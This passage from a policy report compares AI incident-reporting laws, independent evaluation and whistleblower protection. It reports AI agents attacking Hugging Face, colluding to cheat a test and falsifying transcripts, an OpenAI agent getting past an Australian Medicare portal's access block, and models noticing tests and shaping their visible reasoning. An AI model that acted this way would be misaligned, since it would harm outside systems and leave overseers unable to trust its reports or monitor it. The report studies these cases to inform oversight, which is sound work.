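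Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including those they use only internally. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the California Legislature. The public will instead get an annual, anonymised report on incidents, starting by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*.

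New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments also gave the state's financial regulator broad power to write detailed rules and enforce the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendments replaced a computing test with a revenue test for deciding which developers are "large".

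The main remaining difference is how quickly developers must report an incident. They will have 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But New York's final law dropped whistleblower protections and an earlier requirement for outside audits, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports.

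| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties fall on | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies, if the model has a link to New York |
| Public documents | Summary of training data | Safety framework, and a report with each model | Safety framework, and a report with each model |
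| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours |
| False statements | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to the Commission | Ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Similar ban |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
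| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

California's ban on false statements covers what a company tells anyone, including the public, about catastrophic risk, while the EU's fines for bad information apply to replies to the Commission. The California ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, according to the California State Assembly. This protects a company whose honest, reasonable estimate later proves wrong, but not one whose executives sincerely believed something without a reasonable basis.

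SB 53 lists in advance what a developer must disclose. It does not give officials a power like the one in Article 91 to send a developer new questions. California's attorney general enforces the law and can use general investigative powers, but a state legislator cannot use SB 53 to demand, for example, a count of escaped agents. In New York, both the attorney general and the financial regulator can enforce the RAISE Act, but an injured company cannot sue under it, as IRMI, an insurance publisher, notes.

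The federal government has tried to stop states from making such rules. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state laws they considered too burdensome. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's complaint about "50 discordant State" standards.

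Companies reasonably object to fifty different reporting forms, and New York's amendments partly addressed this. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Meanwhile, on 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom gave a group of experts two months to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws, and urged Congress to make California's rules a national minimum, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

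### €900 million or $1 million

If a developer with a worldwide turnover of €30 billion gave a regulator misleading information about an incident, the EU could fine it up to 3% of that turnover, or €900 million. California could fine it up to $1 million for each violation. At about $1.09 to the euro, the EU maximum is roughly 980 times California's maximum for a single violation. The EU fine would equal about eleven days of the developer's turnover, and the California fine about sixteen minutes.

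Even ten violations in California would cost the developer only about 1% of the European maximum. If the developer thinks it has a one in ten chance of being caught, its expected fine is at most €90 million in Europe and $100,000 for a single violation in California. The Californian amount may be less than its lawyers would charge to prepare a careful answer.

The Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum fine for one bad reply, since it has to consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. In California, a violation may cost a developer more than the small fine, because a finding that it lied about catastrophic risk would give customers a reason to leave and other regulators a reason to investigate. Legislators may have relied on these consequences when they cut the maximum fine from $10 million, but they are a weaker threat to a company with little reputation for safety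 to lose.

Large fines may also make important information harder to find. A company that could be fined €900 million for an incomplete answer may send the Commission thousands of pages, with the important fact on one of them. The AI Office then needs enough expert staff to find it.

### What Britain lacks

On 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, asked the minister for AI what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face attack, and whether they were adequate. The letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), set a deadline of 18 September for a reply. Britain had no law requiring frontier developers to report such incidents. Its AI Security Institute can test a model only if the developer agrees. In September, Anthropic lawfully decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute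 before release.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned the four companies in October and published *Guardrails for Growth* in November. *Guardrails for Growth* lists ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, which the Society for Computers & Law sets out in full. The table compares them with what the EU and California provide.

| Weakness in Britain | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
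| No definition of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds | Developers set their own limits under the Code | Developers set their own limits |
| No legal power to access models | Article 92 | None in SB 53 |
| No independent verification of safety claims | The Commission can appoint experts | Developers describe any outside assessment |
| Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | Disputed, because of the research exemption | Confidential risk summaries for internal use |
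| No mandatory, independently scrutinised assessment before deployment | Model Report to the AI Office | Public report, with no outside check |
| No mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses | Serious incidents | Mostly incidents that cause injury or catastrophe |
| No power to halt unsafe development or deployment | Requests to withdraw a model, backed by fines | None in SB 53 |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Recall, which cannot retrieve copies | None in SB 53 |
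| Inadequate liability and redress | Left to other laws | Left to other laws |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Confidential reporting tool | Limits on policies that silence staff |

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. The bill would create a regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, and block or suspend a model. These powers would go further than the EU's, because the regulator could act while a company was still building a model. They would also avoid most of the argument about the research exemption.

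The MPs would keep the regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. Companies may speak more freely to the institute's scientists if those scientists cannot punish them. But the regulator might not learn what the institute knows, so the bill would have to say what the two can share. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, since they answer to Parliament. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had also called for an AI bill. Governments normally reply to a select committee within two months, so a response to the November report is due in January 2027.

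### The Medicare portal under each law

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking up Australian health spending figures when a government website refused it access to some files. The site publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent got around the block, read non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. OpenAI said the agent was taking part in an internal evaluation and saw only aggregate statistics and internal file names.

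OpenAI discovered the episode in August, during the review it began after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 23 September and complained about the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported.

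OpenAI has not said which day in August it learned of the breach, so the table shows the deadlines that would apply if it learned on the first or last day of the month. The table assumes that New York's law was already in force. The EU row is for a hypothetical breach of the same kind at a Portuguese government portal, because the Act deals with risks in Europe.

| Law | Would OpenAI have had to report it? | Deadline if it learned on 1 August | Deadline if it learned on 31 August |
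|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 6 August | 5 September |
| California SB 53 | Probably not | 16 August | 15 September |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably not | 4 August | 3 September |
| Britain | No | None | None |

In Europe, the case would depend on whether the breach was "serious". Defeating a government's access controls and writing to its server sounds serious, but OpenAI could quote Marles in its defence. The research exemption would help OpenAI less here than in the Hugging Face case, because this agent seems to have been using the live internet as part of its task.

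California law would probably not have required OpenAI to disclose the Medicare incident. The legislature narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and the enacted text counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers catastrophes, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare agent got past the Australian government's controls, but nothing published suggests that it deceived OpenAI. New York adopted some of California's key definitions, so its 72-hour deadline would probably not have applied either.

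None of these laws would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. The reports go to the AI Office or to a state agency, and the organisation whose system the agent entered might not learn of the breach. The Australian government had not detected the breach itself, so it relied entirely on OpenAI to disclose it.

A first report can be brief. New York will ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. OpenAI could fairly say that it needed time to establish what its agent had done, and that an early, mistaken warning might have caused needless alarm about patient records. Even so, it could probably have written a report this short within days of finding the breach and sent the details later.

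Legislators could widen the definition of an incident, but they would have to decide how far. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had acted outside acceptable bounds. If each case required a separate report within 72 hours, officials could not read them all, and the serious ones would be hard to find. A workable law could require a separate report, with a copy to the victim, whenever an agent enters someone else's system without permission. Companies could report the remaining cases as regular totals by type, which would also give lawmakers the count they have sought since August.

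## Can independent evaluators check a company's answers?

Disclosure laws mostly rely on what AI companies report about themselves. An independent evaluator, a body outside the company that tests its models or examines its records, can check whether those reports are true. So far, evaluators have generally needed the company's permission.

### What an evaluator needs

Suppose a company tells a legislature that its newest model has never left its test environment without permission. To check this, an evaluator needs access to that model, which the company may use internally but never have released. The evaluator also needs the records of past tests, a way to confirm that no records are missing, and interviews with the people who ran the tests. Those people have to feel free to talk, which is an issue in the dispute over three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026.

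The evaluator also needs enough time, freedom to publish, and income that doesn't depend on the result. If it finds an escape but needs the company's approval to say so, the legislature may never learn that it was misled. If its next contract depends on a favorable result, it has a reason to search less thoroughly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds expertise to these requirements, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong, and rules out evaluators who own shares in the company.

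Companies have sometimes met several of these conditions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR (2026) also reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic was still revising the public version, so METR said it would publish a new review if any changes affected its opinion. Without such a commitment, a company could edit its report after getting a favourable review.

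### Six days inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working under contract to METR. OpenAI planned for them to spend two days at its offices at the end of July, then invited them back for two more days on 5 August and another two on 15 August.

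METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes how agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, worked together to cheat on their test, and sometimes falsified records of what they had done. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. People had previously believed that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

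OpenAI published its own report the same day. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thought OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what was already known and contained too little about the company's decisions, but was astonished by METR's findings.

The researchers also checked whether their evidence was complete. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted in a draft that this selection left gaps, and OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. They then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. If the investigation had ended after four days, it would have relied on the much smaller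 sample that OpenAI first selected.

### What the investigation could not settle

The researchers couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking away a model that has just attacked another company is sensible, but it meant nobody could rerun the test to see what set off the behaviour. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

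OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of the transcripts came from the last week of that period. These dates excluded the agents' earlier use of message boards, which began in May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, and whether they cooperated. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test's design had contributed to the agents' behavior. The question was fair, but a yes would also make OpenAI look better. METR found that the design probably had contributed, because the test's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to break into by the intended method.

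METR and OpenAI agreed that anything beyond the questions was out of scope. This excluded when OpenAI's staff first knew about the behaviour, who let the tests continue, and whether the company's safeguards were adequate. Lawmakers could therefore read a thorough investigation of the agents and learn little about the people in charge of them.

The roughly 1,300 transcripts were also far too much for three people to read. Even at a million tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), they would have taken one person about 30 years of full-time work, and many were several times longer. The researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk called the model's analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short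 leash*. METR found no sign that the model had lied but could not rule this out.

The records were not entirely reliable either, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The cases the researchers found were obvious tests of the technique, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to spot.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. To protect its intellectual property, it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and cut some details of how the main model was trained. METR stated that, apart from cuts marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Such a statement is valuable because readers can learn whether the missing material matters without seeing it.

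### Were the investigators "hand-picked"?

Casar called the researchers "hand-picked investigators", and he was right that the company controlled the arrangement. It invited the researchers, defined the period, supplied the data and could edit out secrets.

METR argues that it was independent because it took no payment from OpenAI and reached its own conclusions. It accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the transcripts, which was a large contribution to the investigation but not income. The researchers also spoke to nine OpenAI staff in some depth and found them forthcoming.

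The best evidence on Casar's side is a footnote by METR's researchers, who wrote that METR depends on good relationships with companies. They also worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in after an accident. These concerns affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. Few evaluators will be as open about this pressure, which any evaluator that needs another invitation will feel.

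Even so, the report embarrassed OpenAI, and Casar used its figures to show that the attack was far larger than the company had first disclosed. OpenAI's control probably limited which questions the report addressed more than it softened the answers. Publishing the logs, as Casar wanted, would not have been enough on its own, because a member of the public would have had the same trouble reading 1,300 transcripts and no OpenAI staff to ask what was missing.

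### Government testers who cannot stop a release

Government institutes have more authority than a nonprofit, but in Britain and the United States they also get access through voluntary agreements with developers. According to a UK government factsheet, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before and after release and works with companies to strengthen their safeguards.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs in October that the institute does not certify, approve or reject models. The institute cannot block the release of a model it considers dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the whole system was voluntary for now, Infobae reported.

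One argument against certifying models is that a government certificate could give the public too much confidence in a few weeks of testing. But even without a certificate, a company can mention in its system card that AISI tested a model, and readers may assume that the institute approved it.

The American counterpart, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, has also relied on agreements with developers, beginning with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

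Britain's access also depends on the United States. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. AISI said in September that Anthropic had made clear nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, later announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all.

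When a company shares a model with testers after releasing it, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the testers can still find flaws for the company to fix. But they can't influence the decision to release the model, and the public has already been exposed to any danger they find.

A company that shares a model just before release may leave testers too little time to evaluate it. Suppose a company gives AISI a model two days before launch, but a proper test of whether it can help make biological weapons takes three weeks. The company could still truthfully announce that it had given AISI early access. Lawmakers should ask when testers got the model, when they finished, and whether they had the version that the company released.

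Wider access also carries risk. AISI has disclosed an incident of unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its own testing, so evaluators need secure test environments as much as developers do.

### When a model suspects a test

Even an evaluator with full access may get misleading results if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Testers can no longer assume that a model believes a scenario is real, although considering that it might be a test isn't the same as believing that it is.

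The effect on test results could be large. A hypothetical model might misbehave 10% of the time when it does not suspect it is being tested, and never when it does. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests but only 20% of real tasks, it will misbehave in 0.4% of tests and 8% of real tasks, so the tests would understate its rate of misbehavior by a factor of 20.

Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse. An OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the same models' behaviour in similar situations in real use. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real cases. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37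 percentage points.

The reason seems to be that models often misjudged the test's purpose. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly, and that six models are a small sample.

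A pass or a failure is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI says that newer models are better at noticing inconsistencies in a simulation, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may not seem realistic to the next. Testers usually find out whether a model suspects it is being tested by reading its written reasoning, but AISI also found that models are increasingly able to control what their reasoning shows. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concluded that some of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening faster than expected.

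Evaluators can check test results against records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Companies hold those records, so outside evaluators need access to them as well as to the model. When a company cites a good result, lawmakers can ask how often the model mentioned being tested and whether it behaved differently when it did.

### Evaluators who stay inside the company

Several developers and evaluators now favour embedded evaluators, who work continuously inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release come too late. An unreleased model could already have done harm inside the company, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Many risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which a test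 of the model alone cannot measure. Apollo has an interest here, because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that every frontier developer admit such a team. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei wrote that they could do this "at the level of nuts and bolts", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

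Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had started work under these terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that they have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only certain kinds of information, such as customer data. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The table compares these terms with those of METR's August investigation.

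| What an evaluator needs | METR at OpenAI, August 2026 | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Data that OpenAI supplied, some of it on request | Internal tools and systems, with some exclusions |
| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed | Staff encouraged to share information as they would with colleagues |
| Time | Six days | Continuing |
| Freedom to publish | OpenAI could redact anything non-public | No company veto, and redactions only in set categories |
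| Pay | No fee, but about $400,000 in free use of models | Evaluators must not depend on Anthropic financially |

Anthropic's written terms are much better, though METR has not yet had to use them to investigate an attack on the scale of OpenAI's. The terms also do not apply to all of Anthropic's evaluators. METR is the only one in the highest of three tiers, and those in the lowest, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. A lawmaker who hears that "independent evaluators" approved a model should ask which tier those evaluators were in.

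Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell, a security specialist, predicted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that some things would go unreviewed. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams, with staff who rotate. Rotation matters because people who work inside a company for years may come to see its problems as its employees do.

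### Would companies write their own rules?

Bank examiners answer to a regulator, whereas Anthropic chose METR and wrote the terms of the arrangement. Anthropic also decided what METR cannot see, and no law stops it from ending the arrangement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it.

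The critics raise reasonable concerns about the standards as well as the choice of evaluator. Amodei wants companies to develop common safety standards while legislation is pending, and embedded evaluators to confirm that the companies follow them. But a company can pass that check by following a weak standard. Large developers could also agree on procedures that are too expensive for smaller competitors.

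Companies do need to be involved, since they know the most about how their systems work. Anthropic also lets METR publish its own view of the risks, so METR can criticise a standard it thinks is too weak. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation include embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and limits on the pace of development. The proposal would also let the government block models that failed safety tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. That would give a public authority a power AISI lacks. Casar replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", and repeated a call to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

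Barring companies from choosing their evaluators is a better answer to the capture objection than keeping evaluators out. A law could guarantee evaluators the access that METR has at Anthropic, while letting a regulator approve them, rotate them between companies and pay them from a levy on the industry. It could also require companies to keep a secure copy of any model involved in a serious incident, so that investigators could later run it under supervision.

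A regulator might struggle to recruit people with enough expertise, and governments have interests of their own, as the reported White House request about British testers suggests. Giving evaluators the right to publish their findings, regardless of who pays them, would protect against pressure from both companies and governments.

Until such a law exists, legislators can question the evaluators companies have already let in, as senators did with METR's president in September. A committee could also ask an evaluator what it requested and did not get, which questions the company ruled out, and whether anything the company has told lawmakers conflicts with what the evaluator saw. If a confidentiality agreement prevents the evaluator from answering, the committee will at least know what to ask the company.

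## What can employees tell governments, and what protects them?

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to Sam Altman on 29 October 2026, which cited *The New York Times*. OpenAI's reply to Congress on 31 August did not mention the warnings.

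No test of a model could have revealed that conversation, and the terms of METR's investigation excluded the managers' decisions. Employees can say what managers knew, when they knew it and which warnings they set aside. LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, adds that the people who built a model are often the only ones who know enough to recognise its dangers. Employees also know which documents exist, so they can help a committee make specific requests. A company may dispute the scope of a request for "all communications about monitoring", but it will find it much harder to put off a request for one message from one week in May.

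### Why one account is not enough

Most employees see only part of a company. An engineer who complained in March about weak monitoring may not know that another team fixed it in April. People who resign in protest are probably more worried than the colleagues who stay, and a dismissed employee may be angry or suing for money. Their accounts can still be true, but lawmakers should look for a document or a second witness before relying on them.

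Another problem is that the employees who take their duties of confidence most seriously may say the least. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a warning about their industry. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories offered few details. They had reason to be vague, much as the companies do, because a precise public statement could have got them sued.

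### OpenAI's exit agreements

The 2024 letter followed a dispute over what OpenAI made people sign when they left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and so risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Altman said at the time that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, but an employee deciding whether to speak could not have relied on that.

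The letter's signatories wanted more than an end to these agreements. They wrote that companies had only "weak obligations" to share safety information with governments (quoted in Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections*). They argued that this left current and former staff among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

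In July 2024, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements to stop staff from warning regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman about this on 1 August. In another letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz, senators asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements.

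A company has a good reason to stop former staff from revealing how its models work, a much weaker reason to stop them from criticising it, and no reason to stop them from reporting a crime. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, already has a rule that forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to keep people from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC.

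### When the danger is legal

In most of the United States, a private employer can dismiss an employee for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Federal whistleblower laws forbid retaliation for reports on specific subjects, such as investor fraud or nuclear safety, but none covers AI safety in general. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects federal civil servants, not the staff of AI companies.

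If a developer cuts a safety test from four weeks to four days, an employee who reports the change is not reporting a violation, because no law sets how long the test must last. Most whistleblower laws would therefore not protect her if the company fired her. The signatories of the 2024 letter raised the same problem about the risks they feared.

California's SB 53 partly closed this gap on 1 January 2026. It forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also protects them when they report violations of SB 53. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem. Contracts cannot take these rights away. Large developers must also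 offer an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on each report.

SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway.

The main weakness is that these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who trains models and notices a danger by accident may not be covered. An older California law protects every employee, but only when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law.

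The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending in November.

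The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters would then have to start again. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), but the bill has had support from both parties. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a separate bipartisan draft that would also protect whistleblowers. That draft would override state laws on model development for three years, so Californians might lose stronger protection than they gained.

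### A share of the fine

Introduction 2605, another of Julie Menin's bills in New York City, would give whistleblowers part of any fine or penalty recovered from an AI company that broke the law, BKReader reports. The SEC already pays whistleblowers this way for reporting financial misconduct. It has awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people, an average of about $5 million each, according to LawAI.

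AI whistleblowers would probably get far less. The SEC pays between 10% and 30% of what it collects. At 30%, California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation of SB 53 would bring the whistleblower $300,000. At that rate, the fine would have to reach about $6.7 million to replace the shares that Kokotajlo risked. Whistleblowers would also get no reward for revealing a danger that breaks no law, and a reward lets the company's lawyers argue in court that the whistleblower acted for money. Rewards would help most where the law is clear and the fines are large.

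### Three researchers and their Signal messages

In September 2026, OpenAI's security staff asked Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety, to unlock their personal phones. A week later the company fired all three in simultaneous meetings, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

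OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak. On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, had reported that the company's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Balesni said investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who worked on METR's report, as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the three had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt denies being the source, and the three researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

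Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI gave them different explanations. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

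Wang said OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access, had opened one sensitive message by mistake, and had reported it immediately. OpenAI later said the access itself was not the problem, but did not say publicly what the problem was.

The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told the *Journal* that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

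OpenAI had a real interest in keeping its model designs secret, and Anthropic also excludes designs from what its staff may share with METR. OpenAI's chief scientist worried that reports of the new technique could start a race to build models that nobody can monitor. The blogger Zvi sympathises with the three dismissed researchers, but accepts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that a company may have legal and ethical reasons not to explain a dismissal in public. Those reasons don't explain why it would refuse to give the employees themselves a written explanation, which all three say they never received.

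Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice. Using them may also have erased the best evidence of whether the researchers revealed anything, leaving neither OpenAI nor the researchers able to cite it.

Even if SB 53 covers all three, it would not fully settle the matter. The law does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports, so it would not protect Korbak's conversations with METR. It might, however, protect his warnings to colleagues. He says he had argued for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. If he could show that those warnings contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to produce strong evidence of another reason.

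In their October letter, the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They asked for answers by 13 November.

No company could accept that promise without limits, because "safety information" might include instructions for defeating a safeguard. The researchers' request that OpenAI set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations was more practical. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations in the researchers' letter. Lawmakers could ask to see OpenAI's rules on working with these organisations.

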